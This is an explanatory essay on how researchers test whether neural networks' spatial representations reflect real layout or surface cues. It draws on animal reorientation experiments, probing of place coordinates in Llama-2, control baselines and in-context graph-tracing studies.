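# Testing whether neural networks' spatial representations track geometry or surface cues

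## What is the difference between tracking geometry and tracking surface cues?

Neural networks that process text or images often answer spatial questions correctly, such as which of two cities is further north or which of two chairs is closer to the camera. Researchers can often also recover positions from the numbers such a network computes internally. Both results could arise because the network tracks the layout of a space, or because it tracks cues that usually accompany the layout, such as the words that tend to appear near a city's name or how high an object sits in a picture. To tell which, researchers need experiments that vary layout and cues separately. Animal psychologists have run such experiments since the 1980s, and most of their logic also applies to neural networks.

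### A rat in a rectangular box

In 1986, Ken Cheng let a rat eat some of the cereal pellets at one spot in a rectangular box, 120 by 60 centimetres, then took it out of the room. Ninety seconds later, the rat had to dig the remaining food out of the sawdust in an identical-looking box that Cheng had turned at random. The corner panels had different textures and two corners had a smell, so the markings identified the right spot. The rats often dug there, but they also dug significantly often at the diagonally opposite spot, where the food would be if the box were rotated 180 degrees. Cheng and Newcombe call this the rotational error in *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals*. When Margules and Gallistel repeated the task in 1988 with rats they had first disoriented, the rats searched the two places about equally often.

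Diagonally opposite corners of a rectangular room have the same geometry. When you face either one, the long wall is on the same side, and when you face either of the other two corners, it is on the opposite side. An animal that remembers the wall lengths and their left-right order can therefore narrow four corners down to two. If it forgets either the lengths or the order, all four corners look the same. If it uses the panels or the smells, only one corner fits. So we should expect an animal that uses the shape of the box and ignores the markings to split its visits evenly between two diagonally opposite corners and rarely visit the others. The particular mistake a rat makes is evidence about what its memory contains, whereas always finding the food would have shown that it had a good memory for places. Cheng (2022), in *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators*, contrasts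 this approach with research that aims to show what an animal can do.

Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, ran this task with people. The room was about 1.2 by 1.9 metres, with one short wall in bright blue. A parent hid a toy in one corner, then covered the child's eyes and turned the child around several times. Of 16 children aged 18 to 24 months, 6 first searched the correct corner, 7 the opposite one and 3 somewhere else, and they did not improve over further trials. Of 16 adults in a similar test, 14 first chose the correct corner and 2 the opposite one, and all 16 chose correctly on the next two trials. Children of that age do use coloured landmarks in other tasks, so poor eyesight or inattention is unlikely to explain their errors.

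Cheng proposed that rats orient themselves with a "purely geometric module", a mechanism that uses only the shape of their surroundings. The strong version of this idea has not held up well. Lee and Spelke (2010), who defend a modified version, report that children rely on shape alone when the room is small (1.2 by 1.8 metres) and when they cannot explore all of it. Sutton and Newcombe (2014), in *The hippocampus is not a geometric module*, add that fish, pigeons and chicks have each combined shape with markings in at least one study.

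*Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features* (Lee, Austen and colleagues, 2020) has the cleanest animal design, testing shape alone, a marking alone, and both together. In a plain rectangle, rats and chicks both searched along the correct diagonal. In a square with one striped wall, the chicks ignored the stripes, while the rats made limited use of them. When the food had been at a striped corner, the rats spent 72% of their time at the two striped corners but did not distinguish the left one from the right one. With the striped wall inside the rectangle, chicks still split their time across the diagonal, while rats leaned towards the correct corner. The rat result is weak evidence, with nine animals and a p-value of 0.05, but it agrees with *Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus* (Gagliardi, Normandin and colleagues,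 2024), in which 14 disoriented mice divided their digging between the correct corner and its opposite on the first day and favoured the correct one on the second and third. Animals can therefore use both shape and markings, in proportions that depend on the species, the room and the animal's experience. The rotational error is still a useful measure, even though the theory that grew out of it is in doubt.

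### Layout, surface, and a word with two meanings

For a neural network, geometry means the layout of the space that an input describes or depicts, including distances, directions, which things are adjacent, and which are in front of others. A surface cue is a property of the input that correlates with this layout but is not part of it. If a sentence places one town 40 kilometres north of another, the distance and direction are geometry. The surface cues include the choice between "north of" and "south of" (with the towns swapped), the order in which the towns are named, the spelling "forty" or "40", and the other words that usually appear near the two names in print. In a photograph of a street, the distance from the camera to each car is geometry, while texture, brightness and position in the frame are surface cues.

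Surface cues usually carry real information, so following one is not always a mistake. A network also never receives the layout directly. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions, describes how a state of the world produces an image, which the network turns into internal numbers, with no guarantee that a given property of the world can still be recovered from them. Tracking geometry therefore means computing from the image something that stays the same when the surface cues change but the layout does not.

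The literature also uses "geometry" to mean how the vectors inside a network lie relative to one another. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes "neural geometry" as the study of how information is spatially organised in a network's representation space. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, which shows that the vectors for the calendar months form a circle. Months have no location, so this circle is not the layout of any place. The paper also discusses the latitudes and longitudes of cities, which do describe a layout, and traces both patterns to how often words occur together.

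Here "geometry" always refers to the represented space, and "the arrangement of activations" refers to how the network's vectors are positioned relative to one another. The two can differ even when a network represents physical space. In MolmoBot, the main robot model in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the two ends of the wrist joint's range are only 14 degrees apart in the world, yet their vectors are far apart. Distance to the target object is a single number, but the network represents it along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances under about 15 centimetres and one for longer distances.

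### Reading and changing a network's internal state

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many vision models split an image into small patches. The network then passes these through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for every token or patch. An activation often contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

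To find out whether activations carry a property such as latitude, researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts the property from the activation. Most probes are linear: they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. The researchers fit the weights on some items and test the probe on others. For a quantity y with mean ȳ and predictions ŷ, the usual score is

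R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the mean every time, and negative for anything worse. In MolmoBot, a probe on the image-processing part predicted the position of the robot's gripper with an R² of 0.92 and that of the target object with an R² of 0.75, in houses not used to fit the probe. Neuroscientists do much the same with brains. In *A population code for spatial representation in the zebrafish telencephalon*, Yang, Mammen and colleagues (2024) predicted a larval fish's position in a 50 by 25 millimetre chamber from its neural activity, with a typical error of 6.7 millimetres, compared with a baseline of about 15.

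A property is decodable if a probe can predict it on new items, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, urge care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions in the activations, so accuracy alone doesn't show which direction, if any, matters to the network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that decodability and causal effect can differ in vision models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the patches showing the objects, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. Changing them in the middle layers flipped the answer, even though a probe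 could read little from them there.

An intervention deliberately changes a network's activations to see how its output changes. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls about in a valley. The activations for different car positions lay along a curve. Moving an activation along this curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly over the hill, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve often garbled the image. An intervention thus tests whether the network uses a representation, but a poorly chosen intervention can push the network into a state that no real input would produce.

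### Four comparisons

We can write h(g, s) for the activation a network computes when the input has layout g and surface s. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* similarly records how the activation changes when one variable is changed and the others stay fixed. With two variables, there are four useful comparisons.

1. **Change nothing.** This gives the baseline, meaning how much h varies for reasons of no interest. Yang and colleagues, for instance, compared the first half of a session with the second. A network without randomness returns the same activation for the same input, so there the experimenter changes something that should be irrelevant, such as replacing a cup with a mug.
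2. **Change the surface only**, from h(g, s) to h(g, s′). This is an invariance test.
3. **Change the geometry only**, from h(g, s) to h(g′, s). This is a sensitivity test.
4. **Set the two in conflict**, with an input on which a rule based on the surface gives the wrong answer. Benhamou and Poucet did this to rats in 1998 by swapping distinctive landmarks around a hidden target. The arrangement of the landmarks then pointed to one place and the identity of the nearest landmark to another. By Cheng and Newcombe's account, the rats mostly followed the arrangement, with slightly worse performance than usual.

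A purely geometric code depends on g alone, so it passes the invariance test, responds in the sensitivity test and follows the layout in a conflict. A purely surface-based code does the opposite on all three. A mixture responds to changes in either geometry or surface cues, and in a conflict its response depends on the weight given to each. Sutton and Newcombe review one theory of the animal results in which the animal uses such a mixture, weighting each cue by how noticeable and how reliable it has been.

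A spatial representation may also depend on a third variable, such as self-motion. Yang and colleagues removed landmarks and reshaped the boundaries of the chamber while recording from the fish, and the neurons' map of the chamber could remain stable. They relate this to the fish staying in the chamber throughout and being able to keep track of its own movements. Stability after a surface change is therefore weak evidence for a geometric code if something else in the input still indicates position.

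An invented example makes the predictions concrete. Consider four sentences about a cup and a plate:

- A: "The cup is to the left of the plate."
- B: "The plate is to the right of the cup."
- C: "The cup is to the right of the plate."
- D: "The plate is to the left of the cup."

Let g be +1 if the cup is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Let s, the surface cue, be +1 if the text mentions the cup first and −1 if it mentions the plate first. The full activation will almost certainly mix the two, because a language model has to keep track of wording to continue a text. We therefore examine a readout from the activation, a single number r = a·g + b·s, whose sign we take as the cup's side. A geometric readout has a = 1 and b = 0, a surface readout has a = 0 and b = 1, and an even mixture has a = b = 1/2.

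| Comparison | Quantity | Geometric | Surface | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with A again | change in r | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B (same layout, other order) | size of change, 2b | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A with C (other layout, same order) | size of change, 2a | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B alone (conflict) | r = a − b | +1, cup on the left | −1, cup on the right | 0, undecided |

In the third row, going from A to C keeps the order of mention but replaces "left" with "right", so a readout that merely registers the word "left" would change too. Comparing A with D exposes such a readout, because both sentences contain "left" but describe opposite layouts. No pair of these sentences changes the layout while keeping both the order of mention and the direction word, so sensitivity tests keep the surface as fixed as possible, and one minimal pair (two inputs that differ in one controlled respect) is seldom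 enough.

### Why good accuracy does not settle it

Suppose a test set contains only sentences like A and D, where whatever comes first is on the left. Then g and s are always equal, and r = (a + b)·g. Any a and b that add up to 1 give identical readouts on every item. The geometric code, the surface code and the even mixture all score 100%, and a larger test set of the same kind would not distinguish them.

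In real data, surface cues usually correlate imperfectly with geometry, but an imperfect correlation can still make the two hard to tell apart. Suppose the first-named object is on the left in 95 of every 100 sentences, and the cup is on the left half the time. A readout that uses only the order of mention then names the correct side 95% of the time. Its correlation with the true layout is 0.9, so a probe with access to nothing else reaches an R² of 0.81. A geometric code that makes errors on 5% of items for unrelated reasons would be just as accurate. Testing the probe on new sentences from the same source doesn't help, because the correlation holds there too. Only the five sentences per hundred where the cue is wrong can distinguish the two codes, and averaging over the whole set hides how each code does on them.

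Two results from MolmoBot looked promising, but only one held up when researchers separated variables that usually occur together. A probe detected whether the gripper was touching the target with 91.3% accuracy, but in ordinary runs, contact coincides with other things, including the stage of the task. The researchers therefore moved the object into the gripper too early, or out of it in the middle of a grasp, and the probe still did well above chance. The model also seemed to represent the stage of the task, since its activations for reaching, grasping, transporting and placing formed distinct clusters. But when the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching, the decoded stage shifted towards grasping, and the share of steps in which the model commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. They hypothesize that the arm stops moving when the gripper acts in the training demonstrations,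 so the model had been inferring the stage partly from stillness.

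## What does it show when place coordinates can be decoded from a language model?

Researchers studying MolmoBot could freeze the robot's arm or move an object and watch how the probe responded, but they can't move a real city. A city's location is correlated with the language, institutions and neighbouring towns that writers mention alongside it, so a network that has learned only these associations may appear to have a map. The best-known evidence for maps inside language models comes from real places, so it is a good case for asking how much decoding can show.

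### Reading a world map from place names

For *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, and saved each layer's activation at the name's last token. Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so the last token is the first at which the whole name is available.

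They then used ridge regression to predict coordinates from the activations. Let A be a table with one row per place, holding the d numbers of its activation (4,096 in the smallest model, 8,192 in the largest), and let Y hold the true latitude and longitude of each place. The probe is a table of weights W, with d weights for latitude and d for longitude, and its predictions are AW. The best weights are

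Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the sum of squared errors on the training places. The second term penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training data. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Gurnee and Tegmark chose the value that gave the best predictions for training places left out of the fit.

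On places outside its training set, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the largest. Using a small neural network as the probe instead raised R² by at most 0.02, so the linear probe captures nearly as much. Accuracy was lower for places in the United States (0.80 to 0.86) and poor for places in New York City (0.22 to 0.36). Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and have "basic ingredients of a world model". A world model is an internal structure that mirrors the states and relations of an environment and that the network uses to produce its output. They acknowledged that decoding the coordinates leaves open whether the model uses them.

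They also described the most important objection to their own result. Suppose the activation of every place in country c contains a vector u_c of length 1, and that the vectors of different countries are perpendicular. Someone can then build a latitude probe by adding up these vectors, each multiplied by the average latitude of its country:

w = Σ lat_c · u_c, so that w · u_c = lat_c

This probe puts every French place at about 47 degrees north and every Australian place at about 25 degrees south, but the activations contain only the country. The probe learned the latitudes from its training labels and stores them in its weights. Nothing in the network places France nearer to Spain than to Australia. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, which is ample room to encode about 270 country labels this way.

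### Word statistics contain a rough map

Psychologists had drawn maps from text long before Llama-2. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together". They counted which words appeared in which paragraphs of three newspapers, and used the counts to compute how similar the contexts of 50 large US cities were. An algorithm then arranged the cities on a plane, placing those with similar contexts close together. Although the algorithm received no coordinates, its layout correlated with the real map, at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

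A layout of this kind doesn't show which way is north, since the algorithm could equally well have rotated or mirrored it. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) recovered the compass directions too. Using word vectors in eight languages, they computed a "linguistic latitude" for each of 25 European capitals, defined as the similarity of the city's vector to that of "North" minus its similarity to that of "South". True latitude explained 24% of the variance in linguistic latitude, and true longitude explained 10% of the variance in the equivalent east-west measure. Louwerse and Benesh also predicted the coordinates of fictional places in Middle-earth from word co-occurrence in *The Lord of the Rings*, according to *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024).

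Karkada and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect all this. They assume that two places i and j occur together with probability

P_ij = P_i · P_j · C(d_ij)

where P_i is how often place i occurs at all and C depends only on the distance d_ij. For an idealised grid of places that wraps around at its edges, they prove that word vectors learned from such statistics consist of waves across the map. If broad waves have larger amplitudes than fine ones, a linear probe can add up the broadest few to approximate a ramp, such as latitude rising steadily from south to north, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. On a two-dimensional map, the bound on the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/√r when the probe uses r wave components. Real US states don't lie on a grid, but the patterns that the assumption predicts for them resemble those in word vectors and in a language model's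 activations.

Coordinates should therefore be decodable from a network that has learned only which words occur together. Co-occurrence is a surface cue, but here it contains enough information to produce a map by itself. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of the earlier work but considered it limited because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities, found weak correlations and used small models.

### The same places without a language model

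Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with the same places, train-test split and type of probe, but replaced the activations with static embeddings. A static embedding is a fixed vector for a word or entity, learned from which words occur together, with no computation over context. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors for names of several words. The R² values were 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText, three widely used sets of vectors.

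An average of word vectors represents a place only crudely, because two places with the same name get the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, trained to predict the words around links to the article and the articles linked with it. These vectors scored 0.79. The table covers only the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Every method tested on both these places and the rest did better on these, so some scores in the table are slightly higher than on the full list.

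| Input to the probe | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B (a smaller language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
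| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Replacing averaged word vectors with a vector for the correct entity closes more than half of the R² gap with Llama-2. Barenholtz points out that this comparison favours the entity vectors because they come with the place already identified, whereas a language model has to identify it from the name. The entity vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place list. Still, they show that fixed associations can support an R² of 0.79 when the place's identity is supplied.

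Pythia and the entity vectors have about the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent can offset many good predictions. Pythia's worst predictions must therefore be further off than those from the entity vectors. Llama-2 is better on every measure, with half its predictions within 758 kilometres of the true location, a little more than the distance from Paris to Marseille.

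Llama-2's layers do make place coordinates easier to decode. Barenholtz averaged the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, and got an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as static embeddings. The rise to 0.88 therefore happens in the layers. Compressing the activations to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors, lowered R² by at most 0.02, so their greater length doesn't explain the rise. The dispute is over whether the layers do more than recognise the place and retrieve its country.

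Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names rises or falls with longitude, to find out which associations a probe of static word embeddings might exploit. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", though none of these words states a location. Country names matter more than most words, but removing the directions they span lowered GloVe's R² for latitude only from 0.47 to about 0.38, so much of the vocabulary seems to carry a little geographic information. Karkada and colleagues found similar redundancy for time. The months still formed a circle after they deleted all co-occurrences between months, because words such as "ski" also vary with the season.

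Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tried an even simpler baseline, with no word vectors at all. Garg trained predictors on counts of the two- to four-character fragments in each name and reached an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places. One reason may be how Gurnee and Tegmark wrote the names. About a quarter included a state or province, which they moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg then asks what share of the remaining variance the language model's probe explains:

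(R² of the probe − R² of the spelling baseline) / (1 − R² of the spelling baseline)

For world places, this is 0.70 for the smallest Llama-2 and 0.77 for the largest, so spelling cannot account for the main result. For New York City, spelling alone reaches 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest. These scores give no reason to believe that the models have a map of the city, though Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the largest model's relatively good score as a hint that big enough models might form maps of individual cities.

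### Country labels explain most of the variance

To see what a high R² on world places requires, Barenholtz built an oracle that is given only the true country of each place. It predicts the average coordinates of the training places in that country. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's.

Most countries are small compared with the distances between them, so nearly all the variance in coordinates lies between countries. Placing every town perfectly within its country could add at most 0.04 to the oracle's score. World-scale R² is therefore barely affected by the within-country structure that would distinguish a map from a list of countries. Barenholtz confirmed this by replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that country, which removes all structure within countries. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

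Reliable country recognition would be enough to produce Llama-2's score for ordering places within continents. The correlation between predicted and true latitude within continents is 0.80 for Llama-2 and only 0.33 for GloVe, but the country oracle reaches 0.92.

Within countries, the oracle has no information and scores zero. Llama-2 does best, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.24 in the table, against 0.25 and 0.11 for the entity vectors. Barenholtz calls the ordering poor for every representation, which is fair if the probe is supposed to recover a map. But the probe was fitted to the whole world, so its fit depended little on placing locations correctly within countries.

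Barenholtz also subtracted from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country label, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Overall R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected if country membership had supplied nearly all of it. But the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's weights probably served mainly to separate countries, where most of the squared error lay, whereas the new probe could fit only differences within countries. A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the variance, so the activations contain a good deal of location information that a country label cannot supply.

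I would not go straight from there to a map, and the experiment itself suggests why.

When Barenholtz also removed the part of the remainder that static embeddings could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing an equally large random part left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So word associations account for some of the order within countries. Associations too rich for a static vector to hold may account for more, and so may membership of smaller units such as states. If the activation for a Texan town contains "Texas", a probe can place the town south of towns in Minnesota even if the model has no map of the United States. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that a hierarchy of such regional labels could explain their results.

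Larger models may have finer spatial order. Barenholtz tested nothing bigger than Llama-2-7B, which is small by current standards. Godey and colleagues found that coordinates become more decodable as models get larger in several model families. They also found smaller errors for places in countries whose names occur more often in training text, although the correlation was mild. This correlation fits an account based on associations, but a model that built a real map from text would also do better where it had more text to learn from.

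### Training a probe on random labels

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it could in principle learn the task instead of revealing what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same at every occurrence. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

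A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with arbitrary labels. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo because it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones.

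Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, adapted the idea to geography. They trained probes to predict the locations of 3,527 cities, then shuffled the coordinates among the cities and trained the probes again, ten times over. Their score is

1 − (error with real coordinates) / (error with shuffled coordinates)

which is 0 if the probe does no better than on shuffled data and 1 if it is perfect. With a linear probe, the static Word2Vec vectors scored 0.50, the large version of the language model BERT 0.56 and GPT-2 0.36. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec came first at 0.67. Average errors ranged from about 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, and Liétard and colleagues concluded that these models held limited geographic knowledge.

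Hewitt and Liang's control is less informative for cities than for words in sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve it for every word that occurred in training.

Each name normally occurs only once in a list of cities, so a lookup table built from the training cities, like the one in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, would not contain the test cities. Similarly, what a probe memorizes from shuffled coordinates doesn't help it on the test cities, so its error should be close to that of an uninformed guess. Comparing a probe trained on the real coordinates with this one is therefore much like using R², which already measures improvement over guessing the mean.

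More importantly, Word2Vec's static embeddings beat the shuffled-label control by a wide margin for city locations, and nobody supposes that Word2Vec computes a layout when it receives a name. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. But shuffling breaks the link between coordinates and names, and therefore between coordinates and every surface cue. A good score against shuffled labels shows that the activations contain something related to location, but not whether that is geometry or association.

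### When near neighbours fall on both sides of the split

Researchers usually divide places into training and test sets at random. With this split, a probe would get an R² close to 1 even if the activations contained only a label for each place's region, such as Bavaria, and no distances or directions between regions. The training set would include many Bavarian towns, so the probe would learn one position for the label from their coordinates. It would then predict that position for the Bavarian towns in the test set, with errors no larger than Bavaria. The random split helps the country oracle in the same way.

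Holding out a whole region removes this shortcut. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest of the world and tested it on the missing country. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the smallest Llama-2, this error rose from 0.07 with a random split to 0.17 with the country held out. For New York City boroughs, it rose from 0.33 to 0.47, almost chance.

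The probes tended to put a country held out of their training data in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout, which the probe has to translate into latitude and longitude. But associations could have the same effect, because holding out one country leaves its neighbours in the training data. Portugal shares much of its vocabulary with Spain, so a probe trained without any Portuguese places may still put Portugal near Spain.

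When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation predicted latitude and longitude worse than guessing the mean would. Llama-2's R² fell from 0.89 for both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. GloVe's fell to −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors' to −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas held out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, more than a third of the way around the world.

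Holding out the Americas is a demanding test because it leaves hardly any training places across a huge range of western longitudes, so the probe has to extrapolate into the gap. Its failure is evidence against the most literal reading of a "linear representation of space", in which a probe could learn the axes in one part of the world and apply them in another. The layout could still be curved or pieced together from local parts. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models locate places relative to a mesh of reference points at several scales, and a linear probe trained on part of such a mesh might well fail on the rest.

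The associations of real place names almost always match their locations, much as order of mention matches layout in a test set that contains only sentences like A and D. Barenholtz therefore recommends items whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours suggest. A prompt can create such items, for instance by assigning positions to words that have no location in the training text.

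## Can a language model build a layout from words that have no place of their own?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then took a random walk across it, moving at each step to the word above, below, left or right. The prompt was only the list of words visited and didn't mention a grid. Llama-3.1-8B, the language model they studied most, had to continue the list with a word next to the last one on the grid. They call this task graph tracing, where a graph is any set of points (nodes) joined by links.

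Even static embeddings can place real cities, because a city's location is linked to the words that appear around its name. Assigning words to a grid at random breaks this link. "Apple" and "math" may appear with some of the same words, but that doesn't affect whether they are neighbours on the grid. If the model's activations come to match the grid, the model must have obtained the layout from the prompt.

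### The grid appears as the prompt grows

Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the most recent tokens in the prompt, usually 50. They then plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages differ most. As the prompt grew, the points settled into a recognisable grid. When the prompt instead listed random pairs of neighbours from a ring, the points formed a ring. In an early layer, "apple" and "orange" were still close together, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their assigned positions in the ring.

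Language models already arrange the days of the week in a circle, so giving the days a new order creates a conflict test. Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual weekly circle stayed in the first two components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted neighbours on the new ring well, so it had added the new layout without erasing the old one.

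To measure how well the activations match a layout, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy. Counting each adjacent pair once, it is

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², summed over all pairs of adjacent nodes i and j

where h_i is the average vector for the word at node i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It is also zero if all words have the same vector, so Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with standardised vectors and got similar but noisier results. The energy fell as the prompt grew, reaching its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. They took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

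They considered a simpler possibility, that the model just repeats neighbours it has already seen. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance that a given word has appeared after l steps is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For 16 words, this is 99.8% after 100 steps. In a replication in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), Llama needed about 1,000 words to put 90% of its probability on valid neighbours. The slow rise rules out a flawless copier, but an unreliable copier could also improve slowly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) uses similar curves only to mark when copying becomes possible.

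### Averaging neighbours draws the same picture

In a random walk, words that are next to each other in the prompt are always next to each other on the grid. Graph tracing therefore removes one surface cue, the words' prior associations, but introduces another, which words are adjacent in the prompt. Any process that mixes each word's vector with those of the words beside it in the prompt will bring the vectors of grid neighbours closer together.

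Six words on a ring have one-hot vectors e₁ to e₆, each with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Any two vectors differ in exactly two positions, so every squared distance is 2 and the vectors contain no information about the ring. The energy, which is the sum of the squared distances over the ring's six adjacent pairs, is 6 × 2 = 12.

Now replace each vector by the mean of itself and its two neighbours:

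m₁ = (e₆ + e₁ + e₂)/3 and m₂ = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3

These two share e₁ and e₂, so their difference is (e₆ − e₃)/3, with a squared length of 2/9. The six adjacent pairs give an energy of 12/9, or 4/3. Words two steps apart share only one of their three vectors, and words three steps apart share none.

| Steps apart on the ring | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/9 |
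| 2 | 2 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 2 | 6/9 |

The squared distances are now proportional to the number of steps around the ring. The energy drops partly because averaging brings all the vectors closer together. Dividing by the sum of squared distances over all 15 pairs corrects for this, and the ratio still falls from 12/30 = 0.40 to (4/3)/6 = 0.22. After this one round of averaging, which uses only a record of which words occur side by side, a plot of the first two principal components would show a regular hexagon with the words in ring order. Those two components would contain 8/9 of the variance.

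Park and colleagues proved a more general version of this connection. If vectors minimise the energy while still varying in enough independent directions, their principal components match the coordinates produced by a standard method for drawing graphs. The theorem explains why a grid appears in the plot, but it applies to any process that lowers the energy, whether or not the model uses the resulting layout.

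### Induction circuits as a rival explanation

Arditi proposes that Llama does such averaging as a by-product of copying. Attention heads in language models like Llama bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and two kinds can form an induction circuit. A previous-token head adds information about each word to the activation of the word after it, so if the prompt contains "apple bird", the activation at "bird" includes a trace of "apple". When "apple" appears again, an induction head retrieves "bird" by that trace and makes it more likely as the next word. In a random walk, every word retrieved this way is a valid neighbour of the current word.

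To test this, Arditi switched off heads in Llama-3.1-8B by setting their outputs to zero, choosing them by how strongly they showed each pattern on repeated random text. The approximate results, for prompts of 1,400 words, were:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | preserved |
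| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | disrupted |

Without its main induction heads, the model kept the grid but lost most of its ability to predict neighbours, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Previous-token heads matter for both the grid and the predictions, as the copying account predicts. Arditi also gave 16 words random vectors of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbours' vectors to each one. A clear grid appeared after one step. In Llama itself, the activation at "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words, as mixing would produce.

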